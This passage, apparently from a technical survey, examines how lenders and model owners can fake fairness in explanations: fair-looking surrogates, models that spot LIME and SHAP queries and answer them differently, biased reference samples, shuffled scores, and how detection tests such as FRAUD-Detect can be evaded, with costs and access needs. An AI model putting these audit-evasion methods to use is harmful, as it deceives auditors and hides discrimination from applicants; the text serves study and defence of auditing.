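A lender can avoid the loss of fidelity by explaining each decision separately, because each surrogate then has to agree with the model on only one person's case. Aïvodji and colleagues tested this on 2,634 women in the Adult data whom the model had classed as low earners, and on 285 Black people in the COMPAS data. For each person, LaundryML built rule lists from the most similar tenth of the suing group and kept the fairest list that matched the model's decision for that person.

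With fairness weighted at 0.9, it found a suitable list for everyone. In the Adult data, every woman's list had an approval gap of zero among cases similar to hers. On COMPAS, each list was at most half as unfair as the model. Each woman in the earlier example would receive rules that fit her case, so she could no longer object that they contradict her own rejection.

Customers could compare explanations with each other. Le Merrer and Tredan (2020) show that a remote service that invents reasons for its decisions must give inconsistent answers for some inputs. A customer who sees only one explanation can't detect this, and the paper also shows that finding an inconsistency through repeated requests is inherently hard. Its result covers explanations of single decisions, so it doesn't show that a fairwashed surrogate for a whole group is equally hard to detect.

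### Why honest surrogates also hide part of the gap

An auditor can't treat every surrogate that looks fairer than its model as a fraud. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, show why. Let $T$ be the share of the model's approvals that the surrogate also approves, and $F$ the share of the model's rejections that it approves. In group $g$, the surrogate's approval rate is

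$$q_g = p_g T_g + (1 - p_g) F_g$$

If $T$ and $F$ are the same for men and women, subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

$$q_m - q_w = (T - F)\,(p_m - p_w)$$

For an imperfect surrogate, $T - F$ is below 1, so the gap shrinks even if nobody intends it to. The honest surrogate in the table has $T = 0.9$ and $F = 0.1$, which reduces a gap of 0.20 to 0.16. Shamsabadi and colleagues also found in experiments that honest surrogates usually looked fairer than the models they explained.

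Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate fairwashing completely while the model is unfair. The equation supports this only for imperfect surrogates with equal error rates in both groups. A surrogate with unequal error rates could match the model's gap or exaggerate it, and a perfect copy would show it exactly. The result also doesn't show that deliberate fairwashing is undetectable, although *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) lists it under "detection impossibility". Shamsabadi and colleagues use the same equation to build a detection test.

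### Comparing the errors in each group

The FRAUD-Detect test relies on deliberate fairwashing usually producing different errors in different groups. In the worked example, the honest surrogate wrongly approves 10% of both the men and the women the model rejects. The fairwashed surrogate wrongly approves 14.6% of the rejected women and 3.1% of the rejected men.

The auditor needs the applicants' data, the model's decisions on them and query access to the surrogate, but no access to the model itself. FRAUD-Detect calculates four rates for each group: $T$, $F$, $1-T$ and $1-F$. It then combines the differences into one number, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

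$$C_{KL} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} r_{w,i}\, \ln \frac{r_{w,i}}{r_{m,i}}$$

where $r_{w,i}$ and $r_{m,i}$ are the four rates for women and men. The divergence is zero if the groups have identical rates. If it exceeds a threshold, the auditor treats the surrogate as fairwashed. The honest surrogate in the example scores 0 and the fairwashed one scores about 0.19, even though both have 90% fidelity.

Small groups make the test less reliable. If 200 people sue and 10% are women, the model would reject about 12 of the women. A surrogate that hid the gap entirely by changing women's decisions would wrongly approve three of them. But an unmanipulated surrogate with a 10% error rate would wrongly approve three or more about 11% of the time. The manipulation that reduces fidelity least is therefore also one of the hardest to prove.

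Shamsabadi and colleagues tested FRAUD-Detect on the Adult, COMPAS and Bank Marketing datasets, using four kinds of model and two kinds of surrogate. The table shows the average divergence for surrogates of a neural network at two levels of fairwashing, with the variation across ten random splits of the data.

| Data | Surrogate | 5% fairwashing | 50% fairwashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Decision tree | 0.136 ± 0.037 | 0.185 ± 0.065 |
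| COMPAS | Logistic regression | 0.143 ± 0.044 | 0.231 ± 0.104 |
| Adult | Decision tree | 0.134 ± 0.015 | 0.154 ± 0.029 |
| Adult | Logistic regression | 0.128 ± 0.017 | 0.213 ± 0.048 |
| Bank | Decision tree | 0.045 ± 0.017 | 0.046 ± 0.018 |
| Bank | Logistic regression | 0.042 ± 0.015 | 0.049 ± 0.020 |

The divergence rises clearly for logistic regression on Adult, but barely changes on the Bank data. Most of the other ranges overlap. No single threshold would work for all three datasets, because heavily fairwashed surrogates on Bank score lower than lightly fairwashed ones on COMPAS. Judging by these averages, FRAUD-Detect would often miss manipulation or flag lenders that had done little wrong, although Shamsabadi and colleagues say that it successfully detects fairwashing.

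### When the lender knows the test

An adaptive manipulator can look for the fairest surrogate that stays below the threshold. The next table uses the worked example to show how fair such a surrogate can look. Fidelity stays at 90% in both groups, and men and women again have mirror-image errors.

| Highest divergence allowed | Smallest gap the surrogate can show |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 |
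| 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.16 |

A strict threshold limits the deception but doesn't prevent it. To show a gap of 0.05 with no divergence, the lender would need $T - F$ to be 0.25, which would reduce fidelity to 62.5%, not much better than tossing a coin. Evasion reduces fidelity less when a model approves few people. Suppose it approves 10% of men and 2% of women, and the surrogate approves only a quarter of those people in each group and no one else. The gap falls from 0.08 to 0.02 with equal error rates, and fidelity is still 95.5% if the groups are the same size.

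Shamsabadi and colleagues ran this kind of attack with logistic-regression surrogates. On COMPAS, one model had a gap of 0.214. With a threshold of 0.2, the manipulator could find a high-fidelity surrogate with no gap, but with a threshold of 0.1, the smallest achievable gap was 0.107, half the original. They describe the test as robust to an informed manipulator, but that robustness depends on using the lower threshold. On COMPAS, even at 5% fairwashing, the average divergence was above 0.1 for every combination of model and surrogate. A threshold low enough to stop the manipulator would therefore probably flag many honest surrogates too.

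The results for Adult may also make the test look stronger than it is. Shamsabadi and colleagues note that their search didn't find the smallest possible gap on that dataset, so a better search could produce a more convincing surrogate.

### What the auditor can do with the same data

An auditor who can run FRAUD-Detect already has the model's decisions and each applicant's gender, so they can calculate the model's approval gap between men and women without running it. A surrogate can't hide the gap from that auditor, so fairwashing is more useful for explaining the gap away, by suggesting that the decisions follow acceptable rules, or for misleading people who see only the surrogate. FRAUD-Detect can provide evidence that the explanation is dishonest.

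The auditor can also train a surrogate on those decisions. This is an advantage over auditing a manipulated model, where the unmanipulated version may be unavailable or may never have existed. If the auditor's surrogate is much more faithful than the lender's, the lender has to explain why. But if the two are equally faithful and show gaps of 0.16 and 0.05, the lender can say it happened to choose a different list.

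*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes one proposed measure of this risk, the range of unfairness among surrogates with similar fidelity. If the range is wide, a lender can choose how fair its model appears, so a fair-looking surrogate is weak evidence that the model is fair. A narrow range leaves less room for manipulation, although all the surrogates might still understate the model's unfairness.

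Hinns and colleagues study a related problem that fidelity does not prevent. A counterfactual explanation tells a rejected applicant what changes would have led to approval. In their example, the model rejects a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. It would have approved her if she were a man earning €28,000, or if she were 31 and earned €26,000 in a permanent job. Both explanations are true of the model. The first changes fewer features, but the second is closer on one common measure of distance. A lender that wants to avoid mentioning gender can look at both and then say that it ranks explanations by distance.

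In their experiments, such selection was often indistinguishable from ordinary variation, even to an auditor with full access to the procedure. They recommend standardised, reproducible procedures over attempts to detect cheating afterwards. For surrogates, a regulator could fix the type of model, its maximum size, the training objective and the random seed before the lender sees any results. The lender would then have to submit the surrogate that the procedure produced, and the auditor could check it by rerunning the procedure on the same decisions.

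## Attacks on LIME and SHAP through their queries and reference data

An auditor with query access can use LIME and SHAP to explain the model directly, without needing the lender's surrogate. But both explainers query the model on synthetic applicants, which the lender can learn to recognise and treat differently. SHAP also compares each applicant with a reference sample, which the lender often supplies.

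### Recognising a synthetic applicant

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a model that treats real and synthetic cases differently. It has three parts: the biased model $f$ that the owner wants to use, a harmless model $\psi$ that ignores the sensitive feature, and a detector that chooses between them:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if the detector classes } x \text{ as real} \\ \psi(x) & \text{if the detector classes } x \text{ as synthetic} \end{cases}$$

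Slack and colleagues built the detector's training set by altering copies of real records as LIME or SHAP would. They labelled the originals as real and the altered copies as synthetic, then fitted a 100-tree random forest to tell them apart.

LIME's queries are easy to recognise. For tabular data, the version that Slack and colleagues attacked adds random noise to every field instead of switching fields off, so a gender code that is 1 or −1 on every real form might become 0.37.

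SHAP's queries are harder to recognise because SHAP replaces some of an applicant's values with those of a reference applicant. Each value is therefore realistic, and only the combination may be odd. Suppose the lender's form again includes taxes, which are always 40% of income. The rejected woman has an income of 0.5 and taxes of 0.2, and the reference applicant is a man with an income of 0.8 and taxes of 0.32. A query with her income and his taxes breaks the 40% rule, so the detector sends it to the harmless model. But a query that changes only her gender still fits the rule, so it reaches the biased model.

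This leak limits the attack. When gender comes first or last in one of the orders that SHAP averages over, SHAP compares a real applicant with a copy that differs only in gender, and the biased model answers both queries. This happens in $2/d$ of the orders on a form with $d$ fields, so gender keeps $2/d$ of its attribution even if the detector recognises every other mixture. Its score shrinks from −1.8 to −1.2 on the three-field form, but on a form with 20 fields gender would keep only 10% of its attribution.

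A field linked to gender, such as a title, would let the detector recognise the remaining mixtures too. But SHAP's scores must add up to the difference between the woman's score and the man's, so the effect of gender has to appear somewhere in the map. Slack and colleagues think this is why their attack worked less well on SHAP than on LIME.

They tested the attack on 6,172 defendants from COMPAS, 1,994 American communities (Communities and Crime) and 1,000 loan applicants (German Credit). The biased models used only race on the first two datasets and only gender on the third. On the first two, the harmless model used an invented feature unrelated to race, and a second version combined two invented features. On German Credit, the harmless model used loan payments as a percentage of income. In the table, "fooled" is the share of test cases in which the attack moved the sensitive feature out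 of first place. "Same prediction" is the share in which the combined model agreed with the biased one.

| Data | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled, one harmless feature | SHAP fooled, two harmless features | Same prediction, LIME attack | Same prediction, SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | | 100% | 80% |

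For one COMPAS defendant, the attack changed race's LIME coefficient from −0.42 to 0 and the invented feature's coefficient from 0 to 0.42, although the invented feature plays no part in real decisions.

### What the switch costs in accuracy

Adding a harmless model reduces accuracy only if it is used on real cases. The share of predictions that change is the share of real cases that the detector mistakes for synthetic ones, multiplied by how often the two models disagree on those cases. Against LIME, no predictions changed on any of the three datasets. Against SHAP, between 9% and 25% changed, more than in most of the attacks on saliency maps. If the two models disagree on half of all cases, the 9% change on COMPAS implies that the detector mistook about 18% of the real defendants for synthetic cases.

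These figures measure agreement with a one-rule biased model, so they give only an upper limit on the loss of accuracy. They also depend on how well the detector works. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, repeated the attack on SHAP and found agreement of 91% to 93% on COMPAS, 83% on German Credit and 97% to 99% on Communities and Crime. The last result suggests that much of the 25% loss was avoidable. An owner could also protect accuracy by sending a case to the harmless model only when the detector is nearly certain, but more of SHAP's queries would then reach the biased model.

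Slack and colleagues varied the detector's quality on COMPAS and measured it by the F1 score, which combines the share of synthetic inputs it finds with the share of flagged inputs that are synthetic. LIME kept ranking race first until the F1 score reached about 0.8, and then failed almost completely. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45 but declined gradually, and only a very accurate detector hid race entirely.

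The owner also has to guess which explainer the auditor will run. A detector trained on LIME's queries did not work against SHAP, and detectors trained on SHAP's queries had mixed success against LIME. Smaller changes to the auditor's settings did not weaken the attacks. The attack on LIME worked equally well when Slack and colleagues changed how strongly LIME weights nearby copies, as did the attack on SHAP when they summarised the reference data with 5 or 15 typical cases instead of the 10 used in training.

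An auditor could look for the switch by resubmitting real defendants' records with only race changed. If the altered records still look real, the biased model handles them and its predictions change. If other fields reveal race, however, the detector may flag the mismatch and keep the records from the biased model.

### Looking for answers that don't fit their neighbours

Carmichael and Scheirer designed a test that needs only the model's yes-or-no predictions and a set of real records that the auditor has collected. For each input, it finds the most similar real records and compares the model's prediction for the input with its predictions for them:

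$$s = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}} + d_{\text{same}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{same}}$ is the typical distance to neighbours with the same prediction, and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the distance to those with the opposite prediction. Suppose the model approves a synthetic applicant whose approved neighbours are at a distance of 3 and whose rejected neighbours are at a distance of 1. The score is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, which is low because the approval differs from the decisions on the most similar real people. A harmless model that ignores race will often differ from a biased model in this way.

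The auditor then calculates how much lower the average score is for the explainer's synthetic inputs than for real ones. The table shows this drop with and without the attack.

| Data | LIME, no attack | LIME, attack | SHAP, no attack | SHAP, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20–0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12–0.13 |

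For SHAP, any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 catches every attack without a false alarm. For LIME, the threshold must be between 0.11 and 0.12, because LIME's inputs are so unrealistic that even an unmanipulated model produces odd outputs for them. Carmichael and Scheirer found these ranges after seeing the results, whereas an auditor would have to set the threshold beforehand. There were also only three unmanipulated models per explainer, so even if the true false-alarm rate were 63%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms.

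An auditor can use the same scores to repair an explanation by discarding synthetic inputs with suspiciously low scores, drawing replacements, and running LIME or SHAP on the inputs that remain. On COMPAS, this made race prominent in the explanation again, and on all three datasets the repaired explanations were close to those of the model without the attack.

An adaptive manipulator could choose a harmless model that usually agrees with the biased one, such as one that uses a postcode strongly associated with race. The manipulator's answers would then fit their neighbours better, and the explanation would name the postcode. A postcode would be a less convincing cover than an unrelated feature, but a lender might be able to defend it. These experiments used only unrelated features or loan payments as cover, so they don't show how well the test works against a correlated feature.

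### Explainers that give the detector less to recognise

More realistic synthetic inputs would be harder for the detector to recognize. Carmichael and Scheirer describe three explainers that take this approach and weaken the attack. Neighborhood SHAP compares a case with reference cases similar to it, EMaP makes changes that follow the shape of the data, and CLIME restricts LIME's inputs with rules that experts must write. CLIME works only with discrete data, and Carmichael and Scheirer question whether Neighborhood SHAP's explanations keep SHAP's mathematical properties.

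Realistic sampling would always change income and taxes together on the lender's form. Every mixture would look real, so the biased model would produce every output and gender would get its full score of −1.8. But, as with projected gradient maps, the auditor could no longer tell whether the model uses income or taxes.

Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) combined the two explainers in *SHLIME* by multiplying each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. On COMPAS, the combined explanation performed well until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, and then declined gradually. When they repeated the original experiment, LIME also resisted the attack until about 0.75, so SHLIME improves on LIME mainly by failing more slowly.

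Multiplying the LIME and SHAP scores also creates a weakness, because a feature's combined score is zero if either score is zero. Suppose an attack on LIME gives race a LIME score of 0 and an invented feature 0.42, while SHAP still gives race 0.40 and the invented feature 0.02. The products are 0 for race and 0.0084 for the invented feature, so the invented feature ranks above race even though SHAP identified race correctly. An auditor who compared the two sets of scores side by side would notice the conflict. Chauhan and colleagues tested SHLIME only with detectors built for LIME or SHAP separately, and acknowledge that a fair comparison would need one built for SHLIME.

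Rule of Thumb, from Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, avoids synthetic queries altogether. It takes a collection of real cases with the model's recorded outputs $C(x)$ and learns how much each feature value helps to predict them:

$$C(x) \approx F\Big(\sum_{j \in J} f_j(x_j) + G\Big) \quad \text{for every set } J \text{ of known features}$$

$G$ is the best guess when nothing about the case is known, $f_j(x_j)$ is the adjustment for feature $j$, and $F$ converts the total into a probability when the model is a classifier. The adjustments together are the attribution map. During training, the algorithm hides random features so that the estimate works reasonably well with any that remain. By default, SHAP makes about 500 extra queries for each explanation, LIME makes 5,000, and Rule of Thumb makes none.

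Rawal and colleagues describe Rule of Thumb as invulnerable to the adversarial attacks that affect other explainers. This is right for the attack by Slack and colleagues, which detects and diverts an explainer's queries, because Rule of Thumb sends none. But the method measures whether a feature predicts the decision, which can be true even if the model doesn't use that feature. If men earn more than women and the lender's model uses only income, gender still helps to predict approval when income is hidden, so it gets some of the credit. An auditor who treated that score as proof of discrimination would accuse an honest lender. The method also depends on recorded cases, and a lender that supplies them can choose which ones to include.

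### A biased sample that looks random

An auditor who knows the data's real makeup can easily detect a crude choice of cases, such as a reference sample with far too many women. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) showed how to choose a sample that gives a false result but still resembles the full data. The paper applied this method to the gap between two groups' approval rates, and later work extended it to SHAP.

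Their attacker first decides how many approved and rejected people of each group the sample should contain, so that the approval rates come out nearly equal. Many samples would satisfy those totals. The attacker picks people in a way that minimises the Wasserstein distance to the full data, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other:

$$W = \min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j} d(x_i, x_j)\, \pi_{ij}$$

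Here $d(x_i, x_j)$ measures how different two people are, and $\pi_{ij}$ is the amount of probability moved from one to the other. In practice, the attacker replaces people with others who are as similar as possible but received a different decision.

Fukuchi and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated loan applicants with incomes spread evenly between 0 and 1. The lender approves the favoured group above an income of 0.3 and the other group above 0.5, so it approves 70% of the favoured group and 50% of the other. The attacker submits 200 people and aims for an approval rate of 60% in both groups. To lower the favoured group's rate, the attacker includes more people with incomes just below 0.3 and fewer with incomes just above it.

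The auditor has 200 independent applicants, knows that income is what matters, and compares the two samples with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. This test finds the largest difference between the samples in the share of people below any income. The manipulation raises the share of the favoured group with incomes below 0.3 from 30% to 40%, a difference of 0.10. With about 100 people per group in each sample, the test flags only differences above 0.19. Fukuchi and colleagues found that the tests flagged the manipulated samples about 5% of the time, the same rate as for honest samples. With 1,000 people per group in each sample, the threshold would be about 0.06 and the test would usually detect this manipulation.

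Experiments on COMPAS and Adult gave similar results. On COMPAS, for a suitable target rate, the manipulated samples were no further from an independent set of records than random samples were.

### Lowering an attribution by choosing whom to compare with

Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, used the method to falsify SHAP attributions. In their scenario, the auditor already has the model's outputs for everybody and knows that men do better than women. The company replies that the gap comes from acceptable features, such as income. To check this, the auditor uses SHAP to compare women with men and divide the gap among the features. The company provides only a sample of each group, for privacy reasons.

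The sample of women is random, but the company chooses the men. It calculates the attribution $\Phi_j$ that gender would get if man $j$ were the only reference, and then finds sampling weights $\omega_j$ that minimise

$$\beta \sum_j \omega_j \Phi_j + \lambda W(\omega)$$

where $\beta$ is 1 or −1, to match the sign of gender's original attribution. The first term reduces the size of that attribution. The second term keeps the men's model outputs close to those of all men, and $\lambda$ sets how much this matters.

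The attack can't work on the lender's original model because that model is linear. Changing a man into a woman lowers the score by 1.8 whatever his other features are, so gender gets the same attribution whichever man is the reference. The attack needs a model in which the effect of gender depends on other features. Suppose a model rejects women with low incomes and approves everyone else. The table shows how SHAP's explanation of one such woman's rejection depends on the reference man, with an approval counted as 1 and a rejection as 0.

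| Reference man | Decision on him | Gender's attribution | Income's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | Approved | −1 | 0 |
| High income | Approved | −0.5 | −0.5 |

If half the reference men have high incomes, gender's average score is −0.75. If the company picks only men with high incomes, the score shrinks to −0.5, and part of the attribution shifts to income. The model approves every man in both samples, so comparing its outputs reveals no difference.

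Laberge and colleagues ran 46 attacks on four datasets, with 200 people in each sample. Their auditor used the KS test on the outputs and a second test on the average output, with thresholds that flagged 3.8% to 5.0% of honest samples. The company knew exactly which tests the auditor would run, and searched for the strongest manipulation that they would detect less than 10% of the time. The median attack reduced the sensitive feature's attribution by about 90% on COMPAS and Marketing and by about 50% on Adult and Communities, where the best attacks also reached 90%. Laberge and colleagues report that the auditor consistently failed to detect the fraud.

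The attack succeeded partly because the auditor was limited. The tests compared only the model's outputs, as in the table, and the company never disclosed the features of the people it left out. An auditor who could compare the incomes of the chosen men with those of all men would have a much better chance of noticing the manipulation. The attack fails if the auditor draws the reference sample, because the company can no longer choose who is in it.

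Hiding several features at once is harder. In preliminary tests on the Adult dataset, Laberge and colleagues tried to reduce the attributions of gender, relationship and marital status together, because the last two also reveal gender. Two of the three attributions shrank considerably, but the third stayed about the same or grew slightly.

### How much an auditor with all the data can catch

Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, gave the checker more information. In their scenario, an owner submits a sample to an auditor, and a supervisory authority with the full dataset can check whether the sample is representative. They studied the disparate impact ratio, a fairness measure, rather than attributions. The ratio compares two groups' rates of favourable decisions by dividing the lower rate by the higher, and regulators often require at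 least 0.8.

The authority runs seven tests based on four ways of comparing distributions. Two are the KS and Wasserstein comparisons. The third, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares how often each combination of values occurs. The fourth, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the similarity of records within and between samples. Some tests examine only group membership and decisions, while others also include the remaining features. A sample fails if any one test rejects it.

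Lafargue and colleagues assumed that the owner knows these tests. For each manipulation method and target ratio, they drew 100 samples and, among those that passed all seven tests, kept the one with the highest ratio. The table shows the best result across all methods. The full dataset had 5,000 people for Adult and 20,000 for the others.

| Data | True ratio | Highest undetected ratio, 10% sample | Highest undetected ratio, 20% sample |
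|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No increase |
| Travel time | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

An owner could reach 0.8 on three of the seven datasets. Two of these, Income and Travel time, started fairly close to the limit, so the owner had little to hide. On the other four, even an owner who knew the tests stayed well below 0.8. Doubling the sample reduced the highest ratio on every dataset, and Lafargue and colleagues recommend large samples as the most effective protection.

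The bank fraud data are an exception because only about 1% of the outcomes are positive, so a sample of 2,000 people would contain about 20 positive cases. If the two groups were equal in size and had 15 and 5 of these cases, the ratio would be 0.33, and changing five cases would raise it to 1. Tests that compare 2,000 records can easily miss a difference in five. Estimating the ratio reliably at such a low rate requires a much larger sample, even if nobody is cheating.

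Methods that invented or altered records did worst. Some produced impossible values, such as an age of −1, and on three datasets the KL tests rejected every sample from these methods. The best methods reweighted real records or replaced one real record with another, as Fukuchi's did.

The tests also reject some samples from honest owners. Each test wrongly rejects about 5% of random samples, so if the seven tests were independent, about 30% of honest samples would fail at least one. The real figure is probably lower because the tests overlap. An authority that corrected for these false rejections would also miss more manipulation.

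It isn't clear how much of the 50% to 90% reduction in SHAP attributions would remain under these stricter tests. Laberge's company only had to match the model's outputs. Matching the applicants' other features as well would leave it fewer men to choose from, especially in a large sample.

### Shuffling the scores

An auditor who draws the sample can still receive false scores for the people in it. In *The Unseen Hand*, Khan and Khan (2026) describe an attack by someone, such as a distributor, who controls the reporting of a model's outputs but has no access to the model itself. The attacker ranks people by score and goes down the list. Whenever a member of group A is directly above a member of group B, the attacker swaps them with a fixed probability. Each person then gets the score for their new position. The list of scores stays the same, but group B gradually moves up.

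Khan and Khan tested this on a diabetes dataset of 520 patients, using gender as the protected feature. With a swap probability of 25% and ten passes through the list, the gap between men's and women's positive prediction rates fell from 0.47 to −0.01, and the ratio of the rates fell from 2.40 to 0.99. They report that gender's SHAP value was effectively zero afterwards, an improvement on shuffling attacks from 2024, which SHAP software could still partly detect.

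The evidence is narrow, because Khan and Khan show the SHAP result only for the diabetes data. On German Credit, a neural network started with a ratio of 0.90, and three of the six settings moved it further from 1, down to 0.82 in the worst case. Khan and Khan also give no accuracy figures, although every swap gives two people each other's scores. Another measure, which compares the groups' rates of true and false positives, changed from 0.03 to −0.26 in the diabetes example, so an auditor who knew the patients' real diagnoses could see that the fairer-looking predictions had made the errors less equal.

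With shuffling, a patient's score also no longer depends only on that patient's data. If the auditor submits the same patient twice in different batches, the patient may get two different scores. A patient submitted alone has nobody to swap with and gets the model's real score.

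## What manipulation takes in compute, access and upkeep

The lender that hid gender behind the tax rule added one column to the form and changed two weights, without training anything or renting a computer. Most other manipulations take some computing, but the published figures are so low that most of the effort probably goes into getting access and keeping the falsification working.

### Compute

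Piland and colleagues fine-tuned four ImageNet networks toward their false map, the SHAM, for one epoch, or one pass through the training images. This took five hours per network on a single RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card. Training one of their iris networks took an hour. Laberge and colleagues needed 30 to 180 seconds to find the sampling weights for a biased SHAP reference sample.

The table converts these times to money at an assumed $2 per machine-hour. Rental prices vary by card, provider and month, but even at $10 an hour the most expensive row would cost $50.

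| Manipulation | Reported time | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| False Grad-CAM maps, one ImageNet network | 5 hours | $10 |
| False Grad-CAM maps, one iris network | 1 hour | $2 |
| Biased reference sample for SHAP | 30–180 seconds | $0.02–0.10 |
| Redundant tax field | None | $0 |

These costs cover a single run, but a manipulator also pays for failed runs. Heo and colleagues used a GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming card, but they set the learning rate and the weight $\lambda$ separately for each network, explainer and type of false map. Both settings varied by a factor of 60 across their 24 networks. Trying 20 combinations at five hours each would take 100 GPU-hours and cost $200.

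Altering inputs one at a time probably takes the most compute. Dombrowski and colleagues used roughly 1,000 optimisation steps per photograph, and each step requires at least one attribution map. Piland and colleagues measured about 50 milliseconds for a single Grad-CAM map. At that speed, 10,000 altered photographs would take about 139 GPU-hours, or $278. The estimate is rough because processing images in batches would lower it and the second derivatives that the search needs would raise it.

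Compute did restrict one attack. Laberge and colleagues needed SHAP scores for every possible reference person, and exact SHAP was too slow on the two datasets with more than 15 features. The faster version they used there works only for decision-tree models, so they couldn't attack neural networks on those datasets. The time needed to search for sampling weights also grows quickly, roughly as the number of people to the power 2.5, so on the larger datasets they averaged the results from five random subsets of 2,000 people.

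All of these figures come from models that fit on one machine. If one epoch on a large production system took 1,000 times as much computing as one on ImageNet, the SHAM recipe would cost about $10,000, little for a company that could afford to train such a system. This estimate assumes the recipe would still work. The published recipes cover image classifiers, small language models and tables of personal data, so a manipulator with a much larger system would have to develop a new one.

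### Access, data and knowledge of the audit

An owner already has most of what a manipulation requires. For anyone else, access is the main obstacle.

| Manipulation | What the manipulator must control | Data needed | Must know the explainer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the model | The weights | Training data or something similar | Partly |
| Redundant field | The form and the weights | A rule that all real cases obey | Partly |
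| Altered inputs | The case files, and usually the model's gradients | The cases themselves | Yes |
| Surrogate | The explanation that the auditor receives | The model's decisions on the people complaining | No |
| Detector for LIME or SHAP queries | The prediction service | A sample of real records | Yes |
| Biased reference sample | The sample that the auditor receives | The full dataset | Yes |
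| Shuffled scores | The reporting of scores | Each person's group | No |

"Partly" means that one manipulation often works on several explainers but not on all of them.

Outsiders can sometimes get write access to a model. *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag, 2024) points to model-sharing sites and to federated learning, in which many parties train parts of a shared model on their own data. A dishonest participant could contribute manipulated weights without controlling the finished system.

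Secrecy about the explainer would make several attacks harder. The method of Laberge and colleagues works only on versions of SHAP that treat features as independent when filling in unknown values. Most methods in the standard SHAP software do this, but the company would have to develop a new attack if the auditor used a version that accounts for correlations between features. Smaller unexpected changes to the explainer don't help and can even make an attack more effective. When Slack and colleagues replaced SHAP's usual reference data with zeros, their attack hid the sensitive feature better.

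Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) say in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that current regulatory practice requires auditors to notify a platform before an audit, so auditors may find it hard to surprise a platform. They also prove that a platform can manipulate the audit if it knows the set $\mathcal{H}_a$ of models the auditor considers plausible for the task. If the auditor accepts any fair model in $\mathcal{H}_a$, and the set contains at least one, the platform can answer as that model would and pass the tests for both fairness and plausibility. An auditor who relies on a public dataset to decide what looks plausible therefore gives the platform the information it needs.

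### Skill

Much of the difficult work is already public. Anders and colleagues, Slack and colleagues, and Laberge and colleagues have all released their code, as have Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) for *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*. Many of the components are standard too. Slack's detector is an off-the-shelf random forest, and Heo and colleagues downloaded their original networks from a public library. Aïvodji and colleagues made some of their fair-looking surrogates with Fairlearn, an open-source tool for making models fairer.

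The remaining work is mostly adapting the code to another model and finding settings that work. AI coding agents probably make this even easier, since it is ordinary programming and the manipulator can check the result by measuring accuracy and looking at the maps. A junior analyst acting alone may still lack the skill, but a lender that builds its own models probably has it.

### Keeping the manipulation working

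If a lender retrains its model every quarter, repeating the SHAM run each time would take 20 GPU-hours and cost $40 a year. The cost would rise to $800 a year if each new model needed another search of 20 settings. Retraining therefore adds little to the computing bill, but someone has to check each time that the forgery still works.

A manipulation may survive some changes to a model's weights without being repeated. Heo and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a manipulated ResNet50, and the false maps survived about as well as they did in the undisturbed network. Noise is a weaker test than further training on new data, which pushes the weights in a consistent direction, so this result doesn't show that the manipulation would survive a quarterly update.

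A more specific change can remove a forgery. Kadir and colleagues studied backdoored networks, including some in which the secret mark also triggers a false prediction. The networks used batch normalisation, a common step that standardises the activations in each channel and then rescales them with two learned numbers. Kadir and colleagues dropped the learned numbers at test time and standardised the activations using the images being tested. Without any retraining, this cut the success rate of attacks on the predictions by about 99% and the error in the maps by 91%. An engineer who replaced the batch normalisation layers for unrelated reasons could undo such a manipulation. A manipulator could avoid this by training without batch normalisation, since Kadir and colleagues found that such networks were also open to attack.

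New data can cause worse problems than undoing the forgery. Suppose the tax rate in the lender's example rises from 40% to 41%, and the lender forgets to update the hidden term $1000 \times (0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes})$. For a scaled income of 0.5, the term changes from 0 to −5. The woman's probability of approval falls from 0.30 to 0.003 and the man's from 0.72 to 0.017, so the lender would reject almost everyone. With the smaller multiplier of 10, the score would fall by only 0.05. Similarly, if real applicants changed, a detector of synthetic queries might class the new kinds of applicants as synthetic and send them to the harmless model, although Slack and colleagues didn't test this.

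Surrogates need much less maintenance. Aïvodji and colleagues used different kinds of model as stand-ins for an updated one. In one example on the Adult income data, a surrogate built for a neural network had 95% fidelity to that network and 94%, 95% and 93% to three other models. In some other combinations, the surrogate no longer met the fairness limit. All the models learned from the same data, so the experiment doesn't show whether a surrogate would still fit if the population of applicants changed.

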